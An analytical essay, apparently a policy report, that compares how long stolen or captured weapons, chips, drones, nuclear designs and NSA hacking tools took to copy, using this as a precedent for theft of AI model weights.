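The American Sidewinder is an air-to-air missile that steers towards the heat of the target's engine. Taiwan's air force used it against Chinese fighters in September 1958 and scored the first guided-missile kill. According to MiGFlug's *Comment un Sidewinder défectueux a armé les Soviétiques*, a Sidewinder hit a Chinese MiG-17 on 28 September but failed to explode, and the pilot flew home with the missile stuck in the aircraft. China took it apart and, under pressure from Moscow, gave it to the Soviet Union.

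The Soviet copy, the K-13, entered service in 1960, according to the EurAsian Times, though another account gives 1961. Either way, it took much less time to develop than the Tu-4 or the R-1, which seems to be mostly because of the Sidewinder's design. The early Sidewinder had only about two dozen moving parts and was modular, with separate sections that bolted together. Amusing Planet's *How The Soviets Stole And Copied The American Sidewinder Missile* (2024) says that this made it easy to produce and operate, and contrasts it with the complicated Soviet missiles of the time.

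Modularity helps a copier as well as the original manufacturer. One team can work on the heat-seeking head while another works on the motor, and each can test its section before the other is finished. If the copied motor differs slightly from the original, the head still works as long as the two sections fit together. Stalin worried that one change to the B-29 would require others throughout the aircraft, but that risk matters much less in a missile like this.

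The Soviet engineers still had a lot to learn from the head. It contained a gyroscope, a spinning wheel that resists being turned, which helps the sensor stay on the target when the missile moves. The head was much smaller than its Soviet equivalents, and the missile also had better steering and stabilisation. Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, who worked on the copy and later became the team's chief engineer, called the Sidewinder "a university offering a course in missile construction technology" and said it had changed how they produced later missiles.

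Air & Space Magazine instead says that the Soviets worked from stolen plans, and copied them so faithfully that the K-13 had the same part numbers as the Sidewinder. Stig Wennerström, a Swedish colonel who spied for Moscow, did pass on information about the missile. Both accounts could be true, since drawings would help even engineers who had a missile to examine. But if the Soviets had both, the K-13 is weaker evidence of how fast anyone could copy a missile without plans.

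### Was it complexity, or a nearby industry?

| | B-29 to Tu-4 | V-2 to R-1 | Sidewinder to K-13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 29 July 1944 | May to July 1945 | 28 September 1958 |
| Order to copy | 22 June 1945 | May 1946 | Date uncertain |
| First test of the copy | 19 May 1947 | September 1948 | Date uncertain |
| Entry into service | 1948 to 1949 | November 1950 | 1960 or 1961 |
| Capture to first test | 34 months | 38 to 40 months | Under 3 years |
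| Order to first test | 23 months | 28 months | Uncertain |
| Numbers | 845 | 12 delivered for the first trials | Mass production, with wide exports |
| Main causes of delay | Sheet metal, engines, tyres, electronics | Alloys, seals, guidance, finding a ministry | A smaller and finer seeker than Soviet engineers had made |

Complexity doesn't fully explain how long each copy took. The Sidewinder was by far the simplest of the three and by far the quickest to copy. But a V-2 had one engine, no crew, no guns and no landing gear, and almost certainly had far fewer parts than a B-29. The R-1 still took longer than the Tu-4, whether measured from the capture or from the order to copy.

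A better explanation for the copying times is how close the copier's industry already was to making the weapon itself. In 1945 the Soviet Union had a huge aircraft industry, with experienced designers, a family of suitable engines and a large bomber already being designed. It had also built rockets, but none on the scale of the V-2, and it had no factory for the guidance instruments and no launch range. By 1958 it had many missile designers, and the Sidewinder was a better version of something they already knew how to make.

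The bomber project shows the same pattern. Soviet engineers reproduced the computerised gun-aiming system but had to buy the tyres, which are much simpler. Pilyugin made a similar point about the rocket. Aircraft factories knew how to build its large, light, strong body, but no Soviet factory had made anything like its small instruments.

One weakness of this comparison is that the Tu-4 also had more political backing. Stalin followed it personally, and Beria's police threatened anyone who fell behind. The R-1 had little support at first, and in early 1947 the Soviet leadership cared more about building an atomic bomb than about how to deliver one. This surely accounts for some of the extra months the R-1 took. But more pressure would not have given Korolev's engineers the knowledge to make a German alloy, and Tupolev still had to buy tyres even with Beria watching the project.

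The aspect of complexity that matters most is probably the number of industries a design draws on. A country can manage to copy a machine with 100,000 parts if its existing factories can make nearly all of them, but it may be unable to copy one with far fewer parts if several need a material that nobody in the country produces. If so, Gilli and Gilli's figures for the growing number of aircraft components are a rough guide to how hard aircraft are to copy, and a list of the parts a country can't make would be a better one.

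### The weapon and the trained industry

The Tu-4 had a short useful life as a weapon. It dropped a Soviet atomic bomb in a test on 18 October 1951, something no earlier Soviet bomber could have done so readily. But the plane could reach Chicago or New York only on a one-way flight, and American losses over Korea soon showed that jet fighters had made bombers like it obsolete. The Soviet air force was scrapping the fleet by 1954, about ten years after the first B-29 landed at Vladivostok and only five or six after the copy became fully operational.

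The Tu-4's benefits to Soviet industry outlasted the aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they mattered more than anything the bomber did, because the project modernized everyone from the design bureaus to the smallest parts supplier. Smithsonian magazine makes the same point and adds that Korolev adopted Tupolev's method of making a senior official in each ministry responsible for that ministry's parts.

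The R-1 shows this even more clearly, because it was intended from the start partly to teach Soviet industry. With a range of 270 kilometres, it was of limited use against the United States. But to build it, factories had to learn to make the alloys and instruments, and six chief designers from several ministries had to learn to work together. The designers formed an informal council, which went on to control the engineering of much of the early space programme. Korolev's team was designing the R-1's successor, with a range of 600 kilometres, before the R-1 had flown. Scientists also used versions of the R-1 to carry instruments to the edge of space.

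It is hard to say how much of this the Soviet Union owed to the captures. Tupolev's cancelled bomber would also have needed new materials and better electronics, so the same factories might have learned much the same things by building it. However, that bomber was behind schedule and lacked essential equipment for navigation and bombing. The B-29 gave the engineers copying it working examples of that equipment and spared them many arguments about what to build. They still had to do the manufacturing, which is where most of the learning took place. The tyres are again an exception, since buying them solved Tupolev's problem but can't have taught Soviet factories much about making them.

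Stealing a model's weights is like buying tyres instead of learning to make them. The thief gets a working model much sooner than Tupolev or Korolev got a working weapon, but misses the years of forced practice that enabled the Soviet Union to build the next one. Sokolovskiy's team made up for some of that missing practice by studying the Sidewinder, but, as Banerjee pointed out, a weight file reveals little about how its developer trained the model.

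## Whether copying has become harder: fighters, chips and drones

The Soviet copies of the B-29, the V-2 and the Sidewinder all reached service within about six years of capture. If Gilli and Gilli are right about complexity, a comparable effort today should take much longer. They tested their argument on German battleships and Chinese stealth fighters. The Chinese fighters have improved a good deal since then, and chips and drones provide further tests.

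### A battleship and a stealth fighter

HMS *Dreadnought*, which the Royal Navy commissioned in 1906, had the firepower of two or three earlier battleships, and its steam turbines made it faster. It made every other battleship obsolete, including those Germany had spent a decade building. Gilli and Gilli calculate that Germany copied the ship in three to five years.

Until 1876 Germany bought most of its warships from Britain, and by 1906 it had little more than a decade of experience in building modern ones. Its navy learned of the idea of a battleship armed only with big guns in 1903, but its yards kept designing obsolete ships until late 1905. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the navy, obstructed research on turbines. Yet by 1910–11 German firms with no foreign partner were making modern turbines, some better than the British ones. Krupp, the steelmaker, produced six-inch armour that protected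 a ship about as well as eight inches of British plate. At Jutland in 1916, the British and German fleets' gunnery was almost equally accurate.

The American F-22 fighter entered service in 2005, about twenty years after its development began. Its shape and coatings reflect very little radar energy, which makes it hard to detect. China began work on its own stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s, with far more access to foreign technology than Germany had. In 2007, 2009 and 2011, Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117, an older stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999. Even so, the J-20 took about as long to develop as the F-22, entering service in 2017.

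The J-20 was not much cheaper than the F-22 either. The Gillis cite estimates of $100–120 million for each J-20 and $143 million for each F-22. They call this a saving of 14 to 20 per cent, but on those estimates it is 16 to 30 per cent.

It is hard to say how much time the hacking saved. The J-20 appeared on a runway in late 2010, only three years after the first intrusion in 2007, so its designers had probably settled its basic shape before they could make much use of the stolen files. It entered service ten years after that intrusion, but some of the work in between would have gone ahead without the theft.

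The engines were the worst obstacle. The J-20 needed engines powerful enough for *supercruise*, flying faster than sound without an afterburner, a device that burns extra fuel in the exhaust. China spent about $22 billion on developing fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, and one exploded in a ground test in 2015. Three of the four J-20s that flew at the Zhuhai air show in November 2018 had Russian engines. Mauro Gilli told Gady that impurities in a turbine blade, or small variations in the width of its cooling holes, can cause a catastrophe. Stolen drawings may not explain how to avoid either. China had trouble even when it had the original engine to study. At one point, its engines for its version of the Russian Su-27 fighter reportedly needed an overhaul every thirty hours, while the Russian ones ran for four hundred.

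Germany and China differed in more than the complexity of what they were copying, which weakens the comparison. Germany already had Krupp's steel and a superior chemical industry, while China had experience building only fighters based on Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. As with the Tu-4 and the R-1, the gap between a country's existing industry and what the new weapon required could account for much of the difference.

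Japan is a better test because it tried to match foreign weapons in both periods. In 1905 its navy sailed mostly in British-built ships, but by 1912–13 it was commissioning battleships that were faster and heavier than Britain's. In the 1980s and 1990s Japan was a leader in high technology and had worked with American arms makers for decades, but its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16C it was based on and cost at least twice as much. Even the United States would struggle to build its own F-22 again. It stopped making the fighter in 2011, and a study commissioned in 2017 estimated that restarting production would cost $10 billion.

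Not everyone accepted the argument. Horowitz had already written that copying specific technologies is not difficult. The brothers answered another critic in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). They pointed out that a Soviet physicist had published the science of reducing radar reflections in 1962, that Russia and China had examined the F-117 wreck, and that Chinese spies had spent years collecting stealth secrets. They wrote that the United States was still unrivalled in stealth despite all this.

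### The J-20 since 2019

China had built only about 50 J-20s by the end of 2019. *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?* (Newdick, 2026) reports an estimate by Andreas Rupprecht, a longtime observer of Chinese military aviation, that China had received around 500 by mid-2026. By comparison, the US Air Force has 185 F-22s. In late 2025, the British defence institute RUSI put J-20 production at about 120 a year and projected around 1,000 in service by 2030. RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats* describes the J-20s of 2020 as relatively immature and the current version as technologically mature.

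China has largely overcome the engine problem too, though it took about thirty years. Work on the WS-15, the engine intended for the J-20, began in the 1990s. According to TWZ's *Our Best Look Yet At China’s J-20A Fighter With WS-15 Engines* (2024), a J-20 reportedly flew with one WS-15 in 2022 and with two in 2023. Prototypes of the engine reportedly produced at least 36,000 pounds of thrust, slightly more than each of the F-22's engines. By 2024 all of China's main frontline combat aircraft had Chinese engines of some type. In January 2026 the manufacturer released pictures of a J-20A in the yellow primer of a newly built aircraft. Its exhausts were consistent with the WS-15, according to Army Recognition's *China’s J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* (2026). The defence website 19FortyFive reports that the engine is in limited production and is expected to be fitted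 more widely in 2026 and 2027.

The Gillis were right that this would be slow, and they said China might eventually succeed. But they also quoted experts who saw poor near-term prospects for China's engines, and that forecast has not held up well. Nobody outside China can say whether the J-20 is a match for the F-22, since that depends on sensors and software as well as thrust. In 2022 General Kenneth Wilsbach, who then commanded American air forces in the Pacific, said the J-20 was not "anything to lose a lot of sleep over", but five hundred of them are a more serious concern.

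The effort gave China factories and a workforce as well as a fighter, much as the Soviet Union got more than a bomber from the Tu-4. China now makes a second stealth fighter, the J-35, and flew at least two next-generation designs in 2025. Complexity slowed the first copy, but it hasn't kept China from building quickly since then.

### Computers, memory chips and lithography

In 1965 IBM began delivering the System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs. The Soviet government decided at the end of 1967 to build a similar family, and over the next two years officials chose to clone IBM's design. The first clones went into production around 1972, about seven years after the originals reached customers. IBM had by then moved on to the System/370, so the clones were a generation behind.

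Cloning IBM's computers made sense because the clones could run the many programs already written for IBM's machines. But to stay compatible, Soviet engineers had to wait for IBM's next design before they could start copying it, and some of the Soviet Union's own computer research lost support.

East Germany copied the same machines. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) reports that East German engineers had acquired and reverse engineered more than a dozen computers by 1970, including the IBM 360. By 1973 the Dresden company Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year.

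A modern memory chip is harder to copy by taking it apart, because its manufacturer's main secret is a recipe of several hundred production steps. South Korean prosecutors allege that CXMT, a Chinese memory maker founded in 2016, obtained Samsung's recipe. In December 2025 they indicted ten people, including former Samsung employees. The prosecutors say that one engineer copied out about 600 steps by hand in 2016, and that CXMT reached mass production with the technology in 2023. If they are right, CXMT took seven years even with the recipe and some of the people who had used it. Part of the delay is easy to understand, because a recipe tuned to the machines in one factory has to be tuned again for another.

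The machines that make advanced chips are even harder to copy. The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light of a very short wavelength, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had finished a prototype in Shenzhen early that year. It could generate the light but had not yet made a working chip. It mainly lacked optics as good as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

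China's copying time can't be measured from a single theft, because the knowledge came from many engineers and from parts of older machines. ASML took about eighteen years to get from its first prototype, in 2001, to chips on the market. China may well do it faster, but hiring people who had built the original machine did not give it a supplier of mirrors.

### Drones

On 4 December 2011 Iran captured an RQ-170, a secret American stealth drone, nearly intact. It displayed what it called a copy in May 2014, and in November it said the copy had flown. The first known operational use of an aircraft from this family came in February 2018, when Israel shot down a drone that had entered its airspace from Syria. By the most generous count, Iran went from capture to flight in three years and to operational use in a little over six.

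That looks quick compared with the J-20, but Iran had less to reproduce. Some of the derived aircraft are smaller than the RQ-170, and copying its flying-wing shape doesn't show that Iran matched its sensors or stealth. A copy that only has to fly and drop a bomb is much easier to make than one that has to be as good as the original.

The Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that crashes into its target and explodes, is easier still to copy. Russia began using it against Ukraine in September 2022, and investigators could soon examine the wreckage. SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, developed the American version, LUCAS. The Pentagon displayed it in July 2025, and US forces announced its deployment to the Middle East that December. In early 2026 they used it in combat against Iran. American officials have said that the design came from a captured Shahed, but not when they got it. The copy was deployed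 a little over three years after September 2022, and the US probably spent much of that time deciding whether it wanted such a drone.

Both drones are quick to copy because so many of their parts are already for sale. A Shahed has a small piston engine, a satellite-navigation receiver and largely commercial electronics, many of them made by Western companies. A copier doesn't have to work out how to make a navigation chip if a distributor will sell one. The engine doesn't need turbine blades that survive extreme heat for hundreds of hours, and it has to run only once. The copier mostly has to build an airframe and fit the parts together, which a small company can do.

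| Original | Clock starts | Result | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMS *Dreadnought* | 1906, commissioning | German equivalents | 3 to 5 years |
| IBM System/360 | 1965, first deliveries | Soviet clones in production | About 7 years |
| American stealth fighters | 2007, first data theft | J-20 in service | About 10 years |
| Samsung memory process | 2016, alleged theft | Mass production at CXMT | 7 years |
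| RQ-170 | 2011, capture | First known use of a derivative | Just over 6 years |
| Shahed-136 | 2022, first use in Ukraine | LUCAS deployed | Just over 3 years |

The starting points differ too much for these intervals to show a trend. But the intervals do suggest that the year matters less than whether the copier can buy the difficult parts. A drone of the 2020s took about as long to copy as a battleship of 1906, even though the drone contains microchips.

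In the 2019 interview with Gady, Mauro Gilli was sceptical about drones and said that the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded away. He argued that simple countermeasures could defeat existing drones, that reliable drones were hard to build, and that most countries lacked the communications needed to operate them. The war in Ukraine has made these doubts outdated. RUSI describes Russia launching hundreds of Geran drones, its version of the Shahed, in combined salvos with missiles, which makes the missiles far harder to intercept. Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian air bases and used them to destroy at least seven bombers.

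His reasoning applies to large drones meant to return. But a drone sent one way to fixed coordinates doesn't need a satellite link to a pilot, and an attacker who launches hundreds can accept losing most of them. China has also copied American designs for larger combat drones. Horowitz, quoted in Penn Today's *China’s beating the U.S. to market on combat drones*, took this as a sign that American technical leadership "is not inevitable".

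### What East Germany's spies were worth

Most of these cases are known because something came of them, so they can't show how much espionage helps on average. Glitz and Meyersson found unusually good evidence on that question in a database kept by the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry. It is a nearly complete record of the scientific and technical information that the Stasi's informants in the West supplied between 1968 and 1989, and it lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants. Half the informants supplied four items or fewer, while one at the East German embassy in Washington sent 5,344.

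Stasi evaluators had tagged each item with keywords, such as "optics" or "IBM". Glitz and Meyersson used the 2,000 most common keywords to match the items to 16 industries. About 100,000 items concerned computers, electronics and office machines. The economists measured each industry's *total factor productivity*, which is how much it produces from a given amount of labour and capital. For each industry, they compared the amount of stolen information with how the gap between West and East German productivity changed over the following three years. They also allowed for the initial size of the gap, and for patent applications as a rough measure of each side's own research.

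More stolen information was associated with a narrowing productivity gap between East and West Germany. This doesn't prove that spying narrowed the gap, because the Stasi might have sent its spies into industries that were about to catch up anyway. So Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only the flow of information they would expect from informants already active in 1970, whom the Stasi was unlikely to have placed with later events in mind. They made another estimate using informants who stopped reporting, perhaps often because they retired or changed jobs. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the original analysis. The researchers also checked 18 other developed countries, which received none of the stolen information, and found no general effect on their productivity relative to West Germany's.

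The overall benefit was modest. In 1989 West German industry was about 2.9 times as productive as East German industry. By the 2017 estimate, it would have been about 3.1 times as productive without the spying, which means the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been roughly 6 per cent lower. The published version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), puts that figure at 13.3 per cent. The spying does seem to have narrowed the gap, but the estimate of how much about doubled between versions, so it is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

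Electronics, the spies' main target, benefited more. West German electronics firms were 5.2 times as productive as East German ones in 1989, and according to the 2017 paper the figure would have been 6.6 without espionage. The figure had been 4.8 in 1972, so East Germany still fell further behind in electronics, but more slowly than it would have without the stolen documents.

Stolen information helped most in industries where East Germany was already fairly close to the West's level. Glitz and Meyersson could not detect a clear effect in the quarter of cases with the widest gaps. The Gillis' idea of absorptive capacity would predict this pattern, and the evidence for it rests on far more data than a comparison of two weapons. Most of the stolen information was also of little use. Stasi evaluators rated only 2.8 per cent of assessed items "very valuable", and those had by far the largest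 effect per item.

Espionage also displaced East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later filed fewer patent applications. In the 2017 simulation, East Germany would have done more of its own research without spies, which would have made up for about a quarter of the productivity lost without espionage. Patents are an imperfect measure, since a firm that uses stolen technology has a reason not to describe it in a public document. But the Stasi also counted savings on research as a benefit of espionage, and put them at 75 million East German marks.

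The spying was cheap. Glitz and Meyersson estimate the gain at about 4.6 billion euros in 1988, while the foreign intelligence service's yearly operating budget was in the tens of millions of marks. Returns like that would give a government reason to continue even if the spying weakened its own laboratories.

The weakness showed when East Germany tried to make advanced memory chips. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann of the state company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit chip, and informants delivered some of both in 1988. The historian Kristie Macrakis, quoted on OODA Loop, thinks East German espionage had reached its limits by then, despite earlier successes such as the IBM 360. Meyersson concludes there that espionage is "a way to keep up" but "not a strategy to become a world leader". A state that relied on stolen AI models might let its own training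 teams shrink in the same way.

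## What stolen nuclear designs saved and what they did not

Most of what East Germany's spies stole was minor. The Soviet theft of the atomic bomb's design was far larger, and both the spies and the engineers later described their part in it. A bomb needs a design and *fissile material*, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Spies could carry the design in an envelope, but producing the fissile material required huge plants. Building the American plutonium reactors alone took up to 45,000 workers.

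### The Soviet copy

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, went with a British mission to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the Americans designed the bomb. In June 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The Americans first tested that design in July and dropped a bomb of the same type on Nagasaki in August. Other spies contributed too. *Notes on Dark Sun* quotes a Soviet physicist who found about 10,000 pages of mostly American reports in the espionage department's safes.

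Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, received Fuchs's documents in the second half of 1945. His team had begun its own design but decided that copying the American one would be safer. Copying still took a lot of work, as MacKenzie describes in *Knowing Machines*. Khariton asked for 70 people, had to explain why he needed so many, and ended up needing many times that number. The scientists repeated the American calculations and experiments, but most of the trouble was in engineering, such as making large explosive castings of even quality. In 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer took charge of the engineering because the scientists knew little about production.

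The Soviet Union tested its copy of the American bomb in 1949. Dennis points out that the work had taken four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. But the Soviet Union was recovering from a devastating war, so a better way to judge Fuchs's help is to ask how long the same engineers would have taken without it.

Estimates of the time saved are fairly close together. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites six months to two years, and the Nuclear Museum reports that some experts put it at one to two years. In Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017), Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, says that the spies saved one or two years at most. If the copy took four years, then by these estimates the Soviet Union would have needed four and a half to six years without the theft, so the theft shortened the work by between a ninth and a third.

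Some of the people making these judgements had reputations to protect. In the 1990s former Soviet intelligence officers took credit for the Soviet bomb, and indignant scientists published secret records to show what they had done themselves. The scientists admitted that the intelligence had helped them avoid dead ends. The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs's treachery may have averted Armageddon* reports the stronger view of Frank Close, author of a book on Fuchs, that the stolen information formed the basis of the Soviet project. That could be true even if the information saved only a year or two, because even with a perfect design the Soviets could not build a bomb until their reactors had made enough plutonium.

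The theft probably saved more effort than time. The Americans had produced both uranium and plutonium for bombs because they didn't know which would work. Fuchs's documents and an official American report published in 1945 gave the Soviet team the confidence to concentrate on plutonium first and build up uranium production more slowly.

### Britain's veterans

More than twenty British scientists had worked on the original bomb at Los Alamos, some in central roles, before an American law ended the collaboration in 1946. When Britain began its own bomb project in 1947, it also decided to copy the plutonium design. The veterans had left their written records behind, so they compiled a manual from memory. Fuchs was especially helpful because spying had given him an outstanding memory of the work, and he had also taken documents with him.

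Britain tested its bomb in October 1952, after five years of work. In 1944 its planners had imagined an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon. The veterans could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but they had only patchy knowledge of how to make the components. For example, none of them knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium without reacting with it.

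The British also ended up with a different bomb. They thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a fully assembled weapon, so in 1950 the project's leader, William Penney, changed the design, and the team changed it again in 1951. The project was delayed partly because the British lacked skill, but also because they could spend less than the United States on fissile material and other parts of the government were reluctant to release skilled staff.

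### Skill that the documents left out

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used this history to argue that tacit knowledge, the practical skill that drawings leave out, is crucial to nuclear weapons. If they are right, each newcomer has to develop that skill again, with no reason to expect this to be easier than it was the first time, and the copies may differ from the original. The Soviet and British programmes fit this account better than the view that a state with fissile material and good instructions would find the rest straightforward.

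MacKenzie and Spinardi also drew on the wartime project and on interviews with American weapon designers. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Within three years the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Designers told them that a newcomer took five years to become useful. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and failed because the subject was "too dynamic".

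MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if the designers retired without training successors, the world would in a limited sense have uninvented the bomb, even if every document survived. A later government would have to reinvent much of it.

MacKenzie gives several reasons for caution. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a motive to say that computer models could not replace experience. They also worked on highly refined weapons, and cruder ones tolerate more error. The first tests by other countries all seem to have succeeded, which counts against the view that a bomb is nearly impossible to build without personal instruction. And almost every programme was producing fissile material while it designed the weapon, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken.

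Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in California in September 1952. Its cleared staff had full access to Los Alamos's diagrams and data, and it did not have to make its own fissile material. Even so, its first two tests, on 31 March and 11 April 1953, failed. The first explosion was too weak to destroy the test tower. Livermore had no successful test until March 1955.

Livermore's two failed bombs were deliberate departures from Los Alamos's designs. Both used a new core material, which the designers seem to have hoped would make weapons smaller. The failures therefore show that full documentation of one kind of bomb was not enough for newcomers to build another kind, but they don't show that a faithful copy would have failed. They are more relevant to a thief who wants to improve on a stolen technology than to one who only wants to reproduce it.

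### Khan's drawings and Libya's crates

In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge drawings from URENCO, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate out the rare form that a bomb needs. Montgomery writes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the stolen plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and that URENCO had already abandoned the design. The plans also didn't explain why the designers had chosen particular materials and tolerances. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler centrifuge to use them, and then had to change all its plans for enrichment.

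Pakistan reportedly received even more help in 1982, when China supplied the blueprints for a bomb and enough enriched uranium for two. Dennis judges that this did very little to speed up Pakistan's program. American officials said China had successfully tested the design in 1966, yet Pakistan still needed several years to master it. One official reportedly compared this to baking, where having the recipe doesn't mean the first cake will succeed.

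Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. He apparently promised Libya a complete production system, including equipment for machining bomb parts, but Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it. American and British intelligence knew about the shipments by 2000. In 2003 they had the ship *BBC China* intercepted after tracking its cargo of centrifuge parts from the factory. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, having never had a working enrichment plant. The seizure makes it impossible to say whether Libya would eventually have succeeded, but Khan said that the Libyans and Iranians had lacked "the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how".

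Montgomery argues that Khan's sales may even have helped those trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. All the buyers used the same parts, so intelligence agencies learned what to look for, and knowledge of the centrifuges later helped them sabotage Iran's. Even so, Iran's programme had been running for more than 15 years before outsiders exposed it in 2002, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*.

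### Novices with a library card

In the spring of 1964, Livermore began testing whether a few capable physicists could design a bomb without access to secrets. The participants in this *Nth Country Experiment* had recent doctorates and no background in weapons. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started the work, and Robert Selden joined them in 1965. They could read anything unclassified and ask the laboratory to run calculations or experiments. They had to communicate with their supervisors in writing so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

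They submitted their final design in December 1966. It had taken about three person-years, almost half of which they spent writing the report and other documents. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a Livermore weapons designer reviewed the design and told them that the bomb would have produced an explosion of roughly the same order as Hiroshima. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that the limit on building a bomb was fissile material, not scientific knowledge.

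The experiment is good evidence that keeping the design secret would not have stopped a determined state for long. It is much weaker evidence about skill, because the organisers left out engineering, fabrication and the production of nuclear materials (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969, *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*). Nobody tried to cast the explosives or machine the plutonium, the steps where Khariton's engineers and the British had struggled. The organisers estimated that the plants to make the plutonium would cost $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run. The participants also weren't ordinary novices, since Livermore placed them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

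R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, argues that enrichment is not the hard part. Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) examines centrifuge development in twenty countries and argues that nearly every state could now build a basic 1960s model without foreign help. In Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp counts 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal technical resources and staff. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete a centrifuge based on Khan's plans, while countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves took two years on average. This suggests that a stolen design can be worse than none if it commits the thief to something too hard to build. The machines differed in difficulty, however, so the comparison doesn't prove that the theft delayed Pakistan by four years.

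One of Kemp's examples is a team at the American company Union Carbide. The National Security Archive reports that the team, of no more than 15 people, mastered the centrifuge within 15 months. But they could rely on American industry and draw on a Soviet design that the engineer Gernot Zippe had helped to develop and then reproduced in Virginia between 1958 and 1960. Union Carbide concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a plant, but would need foreign assistance to do it quickly.

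*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, by contrast, holds that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and relied on buying abroad. Iraq's experience partly supports this view. Its weapons programme began in the mid-1970s and bought furnaces, presses and other specialised equipment from Western companies, but Iraq still had no bomb by 1991. Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981, but Iraq was also short of skilled people. Kemp may be right about what a competent small team can do, even if some governments fail to assemble one.

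### A design and a finished product

The most useful secret was probably that a bomb could work at all, which the United States revealed at Hiroshima. Moscow then made its modest research effort a top-priority programme. The participants in the Nth Country Experiment also counted this knowledge among their main advantages over the wartime scientists. Detailed drawings saved less time, perhaps a year or two for a country that already had excellent physicists. Spies could not steal an industry to make fissile material, or the skill to run it. Carrigan finds that successful nuclear states almost always used their own people for this work, often after sending them to train in foreign laboratories.

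A design is a set of instructions for building something, whereas a model's weights are the finished product. Fuchs's description is most like a training recipe, because someone who stole the recipe would still have to train the model, just as the Soviet Union still had to make plutonium. The Soviet Union took four years to copy the bomb and Britain took five, but those times don't indicate how soon a thief could use stolen weights.

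Stealing weights is more like obtaining a finished bomb than a design. In 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to supply China with a prototype bomb but broke its promise, and China did not test a bomb of its own until 1964. Even if the prototype had arrived, China would have had only one bomb and would still have had to learn to make more, whereas anyone who has a weight file can copy it.

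## How fast stolen hacking tools were reused

Hacking tools are a closer precedent for model weights than bomb designs are, because a thief can copy and run them without a factory. The most valuable tools contain an *exploit*, code that uses a flaw in software to gain access or control. An exploit works until the victim installs a *patch*, an update from the software's maker that removes the flaw. A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers find before the maker has a patch.

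Attackers have used leaked exploits within about two days of the leak. In other cases nobody knows how long it took, because the owner never found out when the tool was lost.

### Spies who copied other spies

Researchers use the name Equation Group for a highly skilled team of hackers they believe is part of the NSA. In August 2016 an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the team's tools, and on 14 April 2017 it released a large final batch. Symantec's 2019 report *Buckeye* showed that a hacking group of the same name, linked to China, had obtained a few of the tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. Buckeye used one against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, more than a year before the final batch came out.

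The tool was a *backdoor*, a program that lets an attacker back into a computer after the first break-in. Symantec thinks Buckeye may have recorded the network traffic of an Equation Group attack and rebuilt the tool from that. If so, Buckeye got the tool because the Americans used it, much as China got a Sidewinder missile because Taiwan hit a MiG with one.

Buckeye still had to write its own program to install the backdoor, which it did by exploiting two flaws in Windows. Equation Group tools used one of them, but Buckeye had to supply the other, a zero-day that Microsoft did not patch until March 2019. The first version of the program could attack only 32-bit computers, and a version for newer machines appeared about half a year later. Buckeye never used the Equation Group's software for managing its tools, which suggests that it had captured only part of the set.

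Eric Chien of Symantec told CBS News that it was the first such case the company had seen, and that it was surprising nobody had noticed for two years. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), from the security company Check Point, described an even earlier case. It traced an exploit used by APT31, another group linked to China, to an Equation Group original from 2013 or earlier. APT31's version, which Itkin and Cohen named Jian, gave an attacker already inside a Windows computer full control of it.

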